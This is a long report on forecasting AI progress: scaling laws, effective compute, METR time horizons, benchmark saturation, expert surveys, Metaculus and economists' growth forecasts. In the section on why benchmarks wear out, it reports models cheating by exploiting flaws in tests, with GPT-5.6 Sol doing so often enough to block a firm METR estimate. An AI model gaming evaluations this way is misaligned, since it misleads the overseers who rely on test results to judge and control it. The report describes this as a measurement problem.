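DeepMind's model Chinchilla had 70 billion adjustable numbers and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives a loss of about 1.94. Making both ten times larger would take 100 times the compute and reduce the loss to about 1.81. The part of the loss above the floor would halve, from 0.25 to 0.12, and halving it again would take roughly another hundredfold increase in compute. Because progress requires multiplying compute, forecasters measure compute in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

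The formula also shows why text might run out. Ten times Chinchilla's training text is 14 trillion tokens, and Meta's Llama 3 had already trained on more than 15 trillion by 2024. According to Situational Awareness, one large public copy of the web contains about 30 trillion tokens after simple duplicates are removed.

### Aschenbrenner's sum

Aschenbrenner combined compute and better algorithms into "effective compute", and estimated its growth in orders of magnitude. A new method that achieves the same performance with a tenth of the calculations counts as a tenfold increase. He took his compute figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends.

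| Source of growth | GPT-2 to GPT-4 (2019 to 2023) | After GPT-4, to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.5 to 4 | 2 very likely, 3 plausible |
| Better algorithms | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3, best guess 2 |
| Total | 4.5 to 6 | 3 to 6, best guess 5 |

His best guess of a 100,000-fold increase is higher than the trends alone support. Both trends grow about threefold a year, which together gives about tenfold a year, or 10,000-fold over four years. To reach 100,000-fold, a company would also have to build a training cluster costing more than $100 billion, which he considered plausible rather than very likely. The earlier period included a hundredfold jump in compute between GPT-2 and GPT-3, which he described as unusual. The error is modest, because at the trend rate the remaining tenfold increase would arrive only a year later, in 2028.

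Aschenbrenner added a third source of progress, "unhobbling", which means removing handicaps that keep people from making full use of a trained model. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had measured such gains on its agent tasks. The basic version of GPT-4 completed 5% of them. Further training by OpenAI raised this to 20%, and better training, tools and supporting software later raised it to nearly 40%. Aschenbrenner listed the handicaps that remained in 2024: models had no long-term memory, could barely use a computer, answered without thinking first and could not work alone for days.

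### From the trend to an office worker

Aschenbrenner needed several more assumptions to get from these numbers to a machine that can replace an office worker. Each order of magnitude had to add as much ability as before, a gain of the same size had to turn a bright pupil into an expert, and unhobbling had to turn that expert into an agent able to do a whole job. Scaling laws predict only the loss, so they don't directly support any of these assumptions.

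The record on exams supports the first assumption. In 2021, when researchers released MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, the best models solved about 5% of them. Professional forecasters expected slow progress, but a year later models solved 50%, and by 2024 they solved more than 90%. Extending the trend had produced better predictions than looking for reasons it would stop.

The comparison with schoolchildren is weaker. GPT-4 beat most high-school students on exams in 2023, yet it could not have done an ordinary summer office job. Aschenbrenner explained this by comparing GPT-4 to a clever new employee who had arrived five minutes earlier and knew nothing about the firm. That is reasonable, but it makes the forecast about jobs depend mainly on unhobbling, which he called the hardest part to quantify. He had no long trend for unhobbling, and his evidence about it was much less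 precise than his evidence about compute.

### Biological anchors

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, made the most detailed forecast based on compute. She used comparisons with biology to estimate how much compute it would take to train transformative AI with the methods of that year. Her estimates ranged from about 10^24 operations, the computation a human brain performs from birth to adulthood, to about 10^41, the computation performed by all nervous systems over the course of evolution. The estimates in between were for neural networks about as powerful as a brain, and varied with how long each training example had to be.

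Cotra weighted each estimate, then projected how fast chips would become cheaper, algorithms would improve and companies would increase their spending. Her forecast for each year was the probability that someone could afford the necessary training. The median date was about 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

Later critics mainly blamed her estimate of algorithmic progress. She assumed that every two to three years, better algorithms would halve the compute needed. At Aschenbrenner's rate of half an order of magnitude a year, the compute needed halves about every seven months. Over ten years, his rate reduces it 100,000-fold, compared with 16-fold if it halves every two and a half years.

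In a discussion on the blog Astral Codex Ten, one participant argued in Cotra's defence that only one study of algorithmic progress existed when she wrote. Another suspected that social pressure had favoured a respectable date. This participant pointed out that her 2022 revision listed about five changes that brought the date forward, none of them simply a faster rate of algorithmic progress. Cotra attributed the revision more to further thought and conversation than to events. This shows how much the method relied on judgement, though it does not prove social pressure.

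Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, had made a more basic objection in 2021. He argued that the computation used by a brain or by evolution is a poor guide to what a machine with a different design needs. If he was right, correcting one parameter does not fix the method. Forecasts based on compute now centre on the 2030s, according to Sarma and colleagues, but those that still rely on a biological estimate are open to the same objection.

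### The "wall" of late 2024

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, had levelled off. Altman replied on social media that "there is no wall".

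OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. OpenAI's cheaper model o3-mini did better than GPT-4.5 in mathematics and coding because OpenAI had trained it to reason. In this kind of training, a model writes many attempts at a problem, a program checks the answers, and an algorithm makes the steps in successful attempts more likely. The model learns to work for longer, notice mistakes and try other approaches. In June 2024 Aschenbrenner had suggested that a small amount of such training might be enough for models to think for long periods. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024.

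Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) reported in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from more than 100 fields, rose from about 5% to 25% between the start of 2025 and October. The best score on FrontierMath rose from about 10% to 25% over the same period. Most of this progress came without larger training runs.

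Sutskever was therefore right that enlarging pre-training was bringing smaller gains, but people who expected AI progress to stall were wrong. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam using tools and 89.3% on OSWorld 2.1, a test of computer use, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Scores on ARC-AGI-3 had also jumped since March.

The way around the wall also limits what a business can infer from the trend, because it relies on checkable answers. These are plentiful in mathematics and coding, but much office work has none. No program can test, for example, whether a manager handled a complaint well. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus argued that many recent gains probably came from code interpreters, automatic checking and other software around the model. The source of the gains need not matter to a company buying the whole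 system, but it matters for forecasting, because a scaling law fitted to models alone cannot predict how fast the surrounding software will improve.

### Time horizons

In March 2025 METR published a study that measured AI by the length of the tasks it can complete. The researchers combined three sets of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks take a person about a second, and the longest about 30 hours. METR paid skilled people to attempt most of the tasks, averaged the times of those who succeeded, and gave the same tasks to twelve models released since 2019.

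For each model, METR fitted a curve relating its chance of success, P, to the time t that a person needs:

P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

The number b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon, the value of t at which its chance of success is 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon does not measure how long the model itself works, and that agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

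The horizon had doubled about every seven months, from two seconds for GPT-2 to 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, according to emptysqua.re. When METR (2026) added longer tasks, it found a similar doubling time of about 196 days over the whole period, but only 131 days for models released since 2023. Most of the later figures below come from *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

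| Model | Released | Length of task completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | About 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About 40 hours |

The last figure comes from METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which uses new and much longer tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the update puts the recent doubling time at about 3.6 months.

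A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, so going from one-hour tasks to one-month tasks takes about 7.4 doublings. That is 52 months if the horizon doubles every seven months, and 30 months if it doubles every four. Models reached one hour in early 2025, so they would reach one month in mid-2029 at the slower rate and in the summer of 2027 at the faster one. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argued in May 2025 that the study was evidence against the most aggressive forecasts, which was correct at the seven-month rate then known. Progress has since followed the faster rate, and Astra's horizon of one working week is only two doublings short of a month.

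Even Cotra, who now works at METR, underestimated the pace of progress. In January 2026 she predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. By March, when she wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she already thought these forecasts were much too conservative. Astra reached about 40 hours in September, although on a different set of tasks.

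### How much the horizon leaves out

Marcus objected that success half the time is a low bar, and the curve shows how much a higher bar would shorten the horizon. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at four hours, a quarter of its 50% horizon, which corresponds to b = 1. If the same curve held at the extremes, which METR has too few tasks to check, the model would be 95% reliable only on tasks of about 50 minutes and 99% reliable only on tasks of about ten. The 99% horizon would need 6.6 doublings to reach the current 50% horizon, so at 3.6 months per doubling, a firm that needs 99% reliability would wait about two years longer. That delay is a serious objection to predicted dates such as 2027, but a much weaker one to 2030.

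The people whose times set the standard are another source of error. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, called METR's sample of people small and biased and its tasks unrealistic. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to test the effect of errors in the human times. Such errors could change a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but every variation tested changed the doubling time by less than 10%. If every human time is wrong by the same factor, the whole trend line moves up or down and its slope stays the same. The reanalysis could not rule out that METR gave harder tasks to more capable people, which would affect the slope.

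Witkin's complaint about realism matters more for business. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, and a program can mark most of them. Most jobs involve other people, unwritten knowledge and goals that change. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do a professional's day of work, because the human times it uses for comparison are closer to those of a new employee who does not know the project. It found similar exponential trends in other fields, but from very different starting points. In the November update, AI models designed evaluations for METR staff, who judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

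AI companies have begun to publish figures from real work, and these show the size of the gap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. This implies a 50% horizon of two or three hours, less than a tenth of Astra's 40. Much of that difference could come from the human times, since Naam notes that an expert who knows the field may finish a task up to ten times faster than METR's participants. The gap is wider at 80% success. Naam estimates that OpenAI's agents reach that rate only on tasks of about 16 minutes, even after he allowed for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and Google's only on tasks of about nine minutes. Benchmark trends would predict horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

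If performance on real work improves as fast as performance on benchmarks, a 33-fold gap would close in five doublings, or 18 months at the recent rate. Naam argues that it does not, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend implied. OpenAI's other figures are more favourable. Its agents succeeded on 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, so the length of task they could complete at that level of reliability more than doubled in seven months. Agents seem to be improving quickly at hard assignments that a person will check, but more slowly at completing short ones reliably. Aschenbrenner's drop-in worker needs both abilities, because a worker that fails one small step in five can't be left alone for weeks.

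### Why benchmarks wear out

A benchmark becomes saturated, and stops being informative, when the best models solve nearly all of it. Sarma and colleagues found that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years. METR's benchmark saturated in about one year. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in its earlier set took people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, so the results for the best models depended on very few tasks. Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours had a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours.

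Models can also cheat by exploiting flaws in a test. GPT-5.6 Sol did this so often that METR gave no firm estimate of its time horizon in June 2026. The pro​visional figure was 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 if METR left those attempts out, and more than 270 if cheating counted as success. Competition also makes measurement harder. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes OpenAI and Anthropic trying to outdo each other's time-horizon scores, which gives them a reason to train models on tasks similar to those in the test.

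SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of how well AI models program. Each problem gives a model the code of a real open-source project and a bug report. The model has to fix the code, and hidden tests check the fix. GPT-4 solved about 2% of the original SWE-bench, and the agent Devin solved about 14%. In August 2024 OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that programmers had screened for fairness. By November 2025 Claude Opus 4.5 had solved 80.9% of them, leaving little room to distinguish better models.

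In February 2026 OpenAI declared that the benchmark had lost its value (Epoch AI, *SWE-bench Verified*, 2026). The projects and their fixes were public, and models had seen some of the problems in training, so they could succeed by remembering the answer. Many of the hidden tests that OpenAI audited were also faulty and rejected correct fixes. Leaked answers inflate a model's score, while faulty tests lower it. A gain of a few points near the top of the scale could therefore reflect either better programming or better recall of leaked answers.

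Outdated benchmarks make it harder to measure a model's ability, but they are poor evidence against real progress. Models have also improved rapidly on newer, harder tests whose answers could not have been in their training data, and have proved theorems that no one had proved before.

### Is AI speeding up its own development?

Aschenbrenner expected automated researchers to accelerate the trend. In October 2026, however, Google DeepMind said that its internal index of model ability was still rising at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). People still had to guide or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and investment in its organisation.

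The following month Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said in an interview that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's recent gains, The News International reported. Both accounts could be true if research became harder and AI's help made up for it, keeping the overall pace the same. But he gave no new measurement, so the October figures are better evidence about the pace.

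METR examined Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and reached a different conclusion about the company. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's best estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI's help with research. Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind that figure from the public version, so outsiders cannot check it. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

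A forecast that AI will complete month-long software tasks in 2027 assumes only that the doubling time of 2026 continues, so it does not depend on further acceleration. Acceleration matters more to Aschenbrenner's claim about automated researchers, but the evidence for it comes mostly from one company, and the most important part of that evidence is secret.

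## Evidence from expert surveys and forecasting panels

Surveys reach beyond the fairly small circle of people who run AI companies or track their models' progress, and include academics with no product to sell and economists who study how technology spreads. They show how much informed opinion varies and what people expect to happen to the economy if AI becomes very capable. They are much weaker evidence of when that will happen, because hardly any respondent has a measured record of accuracy on twenty-year forecasts.

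### AI researchers in 2023

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report what was then the largest survey of AI researchers, conducted in October 2023. They emailed people who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, offering $50 to take part. Of the 18,459 people whose addresses worked, 2,778 replied, a response rate of 15%. Researchers with strong views might have been more likely to reply, so the invitation described the subject only vaguely. Grace and colleagues looked for signs of this bias and found none large enough to matter much.

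Grace and colleagues asked 1,714 people when HLMI, or machines doing every task better than people, would be feasible. They told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", so the answers concern capability alone. Each person gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average probability of HLMI reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047.

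In the same month, Legg gave AGI a 50% chance by 2028. He had a much less capable system in mind than the researchers did, so they did not necessarily disagree. The average respondent thought machines might well not beat people at everything for decades, but still gave them about a 10% chance of doing so within four years, which is fairly high for such a strict standard.

The respondents' median estimates were a 20% chance that worldwide technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and an 80% chance within thirty years.

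Grace had run similar surveys in 2016 and 2022. The first, published as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), had 352 respondents. In all three surveys, Grace also asked about full automation of labour (FAOL), which applies the same standard to whole occupations.

| Year of survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

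The expected date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) came forward by one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then by 13 years in the little more than a year before the next survey, which followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Forecasts for nearer events changed much less. For 32 specific tasks that appeared in both of the later surveys, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, the expected date came forward by only one year on average. Most of those tasks were already less than ten years away, so their dates had less room to move. But the wait for HLMI shrank by about a third, and the same proportional cut would have brought a task seven years away forward by more than two years. Respondents seem to hold the distant dates loosely and to revise them a good deal as the mood of the field changes.

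Respondents could also be badly wrong about particular tasks. They expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as those with a million-dollar prize from the Clay Institute. OpenAI's models solved one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, three years later.

Respondents answered the survey in 2023, almost a year before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, so it is older than it looks in many citations. It appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025, and in early 2026 Sarma and colleagues still treated it as the most recent large survey of experts.

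### Two questions, 69 years apart

The gap between the 2047 forecast for tasks and the 2116 forecast for occupations is hard to justify, because occupations consist of tasks. Grace and colleagues assigned the questions at random, so differences between the respondents can't explain the gap. Both earlier surveys also had a gap of more than sixty years.

"Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI" offers several possible explanations for why respondents expected full automation of labor (FAOL) later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), without settling on one. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents had to say when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. The most common choices were computing and mathematical jobs, which include their own. Thinking about hard cases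 may have made them more cautious. They may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or thought about adoption despite the instruction to ignore it. Only the HLMI question told them to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

Averaging the forecasts can make a modest difference of opinion look very large. Suppose that six researchers in ten are certain of full automation by 2050 and the other four are certain it will come after 2150. The average probability reaches 50% by 2050. If two of the six join the later group, the average stays at 40% for a century and doesn't reach 50% until after 2150. The early part of the curve is steadier, and the dates for a 10% chance of HLMI and of FAOL, 2027 and 2037, are only ten years apart.

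The wording of the question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) also affected the answers. Grace and colleagues asked half the respondents to name the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. They asked the other half how likely it was to exist within 10, 20 and 40 years. People who named years put the 50% point 17 years away, in about 2040, while people who gave probabilities put it 34 years away, in about 2057. Nobody knows which method is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues weighted them equally to get the published date of 2047.

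A writer can therefore cite the same survey for 2040, 2047, 2057 or 2116 as the year AI researchers expect machines to outperform people. By comparison, changing the definition may have little effect. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey in which another team defined HLMI as machines that beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, a noticeably lower bar than every task. Respondents gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2060, almost exactly the date that the stricter definition had produced in 2016. People seem to answer a general question about human-level AI, regardless of the exact definition.

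These surveys mainly show that experts disagree. In autumn 2023, a separate canvass asked 231 experts whether there would be a scientific consensus by 2040 that AGI had been achieved. Imagining the Digital Future's *Thoughts on artificial general intelligence* reports that 45% thought this likely and 49% thought it unlikely.

### Are current methods enough?

Critics of short timelines often cite a survey that AAAI (2025), a scientific society for AI researchers, published in March 2025. When asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI, 76% of those who answered chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

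The question was about methods, so the answer doesn't imply a date. A researcher could consistently say that today's approaches will fail and that HLMI will arrive by 2047, because someone may invent a better approach before then. The question also covered all current approaches, but The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, narrowed it to language models.

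The survey had 475 respondents, of whom 67% worked mainly in universities, 19% worked in corporate research and about a fifth were students. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on, so the 76% is a share of only those who chose AGI. About 55% chose reasoning, and 31% chose AI in robots and other physical bodies. Many respondents also favoured a different tradition, symbolic AI, which works by explicit rules and logic. Of those who answered on reasoning, 62% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic.

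This is evidence against Aschenbrenner's expectation that scaling up the same methods would be enough, since most of these experts understood the methods well. But it quickly became dated, because much of the progress since has come from reasoning training and from the software around the models. The sceptics underestimated current approaches if these advances count as scaling them up. If the advances count as something new, the sceptics were right that scaling wasn't enough, but that didn't give businesses more time to prepare for AGI.

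### Metaculus and its two AGI questions

Metaculus is a forecasting website where anyone can give a probability distribution for a future event and later receive a score. Its questions have resolution criteria, which are rules set in advance for deciding when the event has happened. Anthony Aguirre, one of its founders, opened a question on "weakly general" AI in January 2020, and a harder one on "general AI" followed in August.

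| Kind of test | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a text-only Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and sound, and judges who try to catch it out |
| Knowledge and reasoning | Work out what pronouns refer to in tricky sentences, at 90% accuracy | Average 90% on a test covering dozens of academic subjects, with at least 75% in each |
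| Technical skill | Beat three-quarters of students on the SAT mathematics exam | Solve 90% of a set of programming problems from job interviews, at the first attempt |
| Learning or physical skill | Learn a difficult Atari game in under 100 hours of play | Assemble a complicated model car from written instructions |

A single system has to pass all four tests in a column. Manifold's prediction market *When will the first general AI system be devised* uses the same criteria as the harder Metaculus question.

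Neither question mentions jobs, firms or costs. A system that could do all office work would not count as general AI if no robot could use it to build the car. Passing every test would not guarantee competence either, since the system might still be very bad at running a project. The weak question's conversation test also follows the rules of the Loebner Prize, a contest last held in 2019, so a machine might be able to pass for some time before anyone checked.

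According to Sarma and colleagues, Metaculus forecasts for the arrival of general AI went from about 50 years away to about five by 2025. The median forecast on the question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* had moved up to 11 December 2026 by December 2024. The median on *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) had moved up to April 2030 by February 2025.

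The median for general AI then moved back. In late October 2025 it was June 2033, with a quarter of the probability before October 2028 and another quarter after June 2045. By mid-March 2026 it was September 2032, according to Longterm Wiki's *When will the first general AI system be devised*. That forecast predates the release of GPT-6 Astra by almost six months, so it does not reflect the results that led Brockman and Huang to declare AGI.

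Metaculus' forecast moved about three years later during 2025, even though the time horizons that METR measures were growing faster than before. The requirement that a robot assemble a model car may explain part of the change, because progress in software is weak evidence of when a robot will have the necessary dexterity. Forecasters also have less reason to be careful with this question than with one about next month, since they may wait a decade or more for their points. Metaculus' written criteria make its forecasts easier to check than a chief executive's remark, but nobody yet knows how accurate they are.

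### Strong AI, modest growth

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked how much richer a world with AGI would be, a question not put to any of the panels above. They separated this from the question of how capable AI would become. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they collected forecasts for the United States from 69 economists, 52 AI specialists (27 from AI companies and 25 from policy organisations), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Superforecasters are people with a measured record of unusual accuracy, though mostly on short-range political questions.

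The survey took eight hours on average, and experts received $100 an hour, but only about 3% of those Karger and colleagues invited completed it. The economists who completed it were younger, more often European and less widely cited than those invited, and the researchers adjusted the results for experience and continent.

Respondents gave probabilities for three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030. An ability counted only if a machine could match people on cost and reliability.

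- **Slow progress:** AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- **Moderate progress:** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- **Rapid progress:** AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. It outperforms every freelance programmer, paralegal and clerk, shortens years of research to months or days, and runs robots that can help in any home or factory.

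On average, the economists gave slow progress a 39% chance, moderate progress 47% and rapid progress 14%. The superforecasters gave rapid progress 13%, and the public gave it 18%. By September 2026, Astra could succeed half the time on software tasks about five working days long. That is well beyond what the slow scenario describes for software but short of the moderate scenario, which requires success on almost all such tasks.

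Each group then forecast average annual growth in gross domestic product (GDP) over the five years before 2030 and the five years before 2050.

| Median forecast of annual growth | 2030 | 2050 | 2030, if progress is rapid | 2050, if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI specialists | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
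| Public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

Most respondents expected AI to improve greatly and the economy to grow at about its usual rate. Their forecast of 2.5% growth was close to the 2.4% average of the previous five years, though somewhat above the roughly 2% that most official and private forecasters expect.

The economists' forecast of 2.5% growth accounts for the possibility of rapid AI progress. Their median forecasts for 2030 were 2.0% with slow progress, 2.6% with moderate and 3.3% with rapid. They gave these scenarios probabilities of 39%, 47% and 14%, which produce a weighted average of 2.5%. If they had expected rapid progress to bring growth of 30%, the rate that some writers associate with transformative AI, the same probabilities would have given about 6%. Their forecast is low because they believe that even machines better than people at most things would add only about a percentage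 point to growth.

The economists expected slow adoption to substantially reduce AI's economic effect, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey. They estimated that generative AI assisted about 3% of working hours in 2024 and would assist 10% in 2030. Even if AI progressed rapidly, they expected it to assist only 24% in 2030 and 62% by 2050. In explaining their forecasts, they most often cited the decades that electricity, cars and personal computers took to raise productivity. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of power, chips and data centres. The fifth of respondents who expected the fastest growth tended to stress scientific breakthroughs.

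Growth of 3.5% would still make the American economy about a quarter larger in 2050 than growth of 2.5% would, and it would approach the 4% average of 1951 to 1973. If AI progressed rapidly, the economists expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62.6% to 55% by 2050. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of the fall, about 10 million workers, to AI. The economists also expected the richest tenth of households to own 80% of wealth, up from 71%. A business leader might reasonably call these changes a transformation, even though growth would stay within its historical range.

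The economists were very uncertain about these forecasts. For growth in 2050 after rapid AI progress, their median range was 1% to 7%, with a 10% chance of growth below that range and a 10% chance of growth above it.

### Do people disagree about AI or about economics?

Tom Cunningham, an economist at METR, argued in 2025 that forecasters mostly agree about economics and disagree about how capable AI will become. Karger and colleagues tested this by breaking down the variation in the economists' growth forecasts for 2030, and concluded that he was wrong. About 84% of the variation came from each economist's own uncertainty, 16% from disagreement over how fast the economy would grow at a given level of AI progress, and only 0.3% from disagreement over how likely each level was.

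The result is less decisive than those figures suggest. Economists at the lower quartile gave rapid progress a 7% chance, and those at the upper quartile gave it 20%. But if rapid progress adds only about one percentage point to growth, that 13-point gap changes expected growth by little more than a tenth of a point. Disagreement about capability could hardly have mattered in a group that expected capability to have so small an effect. Karger and colleagues also concede that their panel may have missed the people in the industry with the most extreme expectations, and Cunningham could still be right about the disagreement between those people and everyone else.

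However, other evidence supports their conclusion about economists. A related panel surveyed in February 2026 thought rapid AI progress was more likely, but its economic forecasts were almost the same. A stronger AI model would probably not change these economists' forecasts much unless it also measurably raised economic output.

Karger and colleagues say people may have stuck too closely to past growth rates because the survey displayed them prominently. The comparison with electricity has the same weakness here as in Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, because AI as capable as the AI in the rapid scenario might help with its own adoption. The economists know far more than most AI researchers about how technology spreads, but no economist has seen a technology like that one spread.

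### "We Must Act Now"

On 13 July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, published a statement that AI "may become radically more powerful" within ten years and that this "could" transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) lists the statement's four organisers as Cunningham, Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal and Anton Korinek. Two days later the statement had nearly 2,000 signatories, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026).

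The statement is compatible with the survey, because an economist who gives rapid progress a 14% chance and is unsure what would follow can sign a sentence containing "may" and "could" without expecting either event. Lichtenberg (2026) noted that the statement was not a set of predictions in *We are driving in the fog*, an article whose title comes from Cunningham's description of the situation. The signatures show that many leading economists now take a very large transformation seriously enough to prepare for it, but they provide no probability or date for one.

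The signatories also wanted different things. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate and prominent sceptic about AI's effect on productivity, signed because he wanted to redirect the technology. He called the pursuit of AGI "an agenda for displacing humans from meaningful work". John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution objected to the whole exercise. He said that policymakers would be steering AI before they had any idea what they were doing, and that he was glad nobody had done the same to the steam engine.

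A month earlier, *The Wall Street Journal* surveyed 16 of the best-known economists about AI's effect on jobs and found no more agreement. Eight expected no net change in the number of jobs, five expected a net loss and three expected a net gain, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026).

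## Evidence from economic models and market prices

Economists who estimate AI's effect on output usually begin with task exposure, the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up. Some of their estimates are too small to notice, while other models produce growth faster than any country has ever had. A few assumptions account for most of this difference. Market prices are another kind of evidence, because investors lose money when they are wrong.

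### Task exposure

The most widely used figures come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), a study by researchers at OpenAI, OpenResearch and the University of Pennsylvania. The study covered 19,265 tasks in 1,016 occupations from an American government database. Human raters and GPT-4 judged whether a language model could at least halve the time each task takes, with no loss of quality. Some tasks met this standard with a chat window alone, while others required additional software built around the model.

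Suppose a bookkeeper has ten tasks. One counts as exposed with only a chat window, four count only with extra software, and five don't count. Her exposure is 10% on the narrowest measure, 30% on the middle measure, which gives the four software tasks half weight, and 50% on the broadest. Across all tasks, the human raters' averages on these three measures were 15%, 31% and 47%.

The figures people usually quote come from the middle measure, on which 80% of American workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed and 19% had at least half. With a chat window alone, only 3% of workers had more than half of their tasks exposed, compared with up to 49% once the raters allowed for extra software. Most of the exposure therefore depended on products that companies had yet to build in 2023.

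Exposure measures AI's capability, and Eloundou and colleagues did not forecast adoption or distinguish tasks in which AI would help a worker from tasks in which it would replace her. They also counted tasks rather than hours, so the bookkeeper's five exposed tasks might fill a tenth of her week or nearly all of it. If all ten of her tasks take equally long and AI exactly halves the time for the exposed ones, she saves 25% of her hours on the broadest measure and 5% on the narrowest.

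The raters knew language models well but mostly did not know the occupations. Their ratings matched GPT-4's about two-thirds of the time on the middle measure. The method rated barbers as fairly exposed because it did not consider how much each task matters to the job. Eloundou and colleagues conceded that if jobs cannot really be divided into tasks, their analysis "would largely be invalidated". The ratings are now out of date and understate exposure, since AI agents can do many things that no software built on GPT-4 could do.

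### From exposure to trillions of dollars

In March 2023 Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani of Goldman Sachs published *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*, which used its own ratings of exposure to AI. They assumed AI would replace workers in jobs where at least half of the work was exposed, about 7% of American employment. They assumed it would help workers in another 63% of jobs and leave 30% unaffected. They based the productivity gain for workers helped by AI on earlier studies of firms that had adopted it, and assumed most displaced workers would find new jobs that were only slightly less productive.

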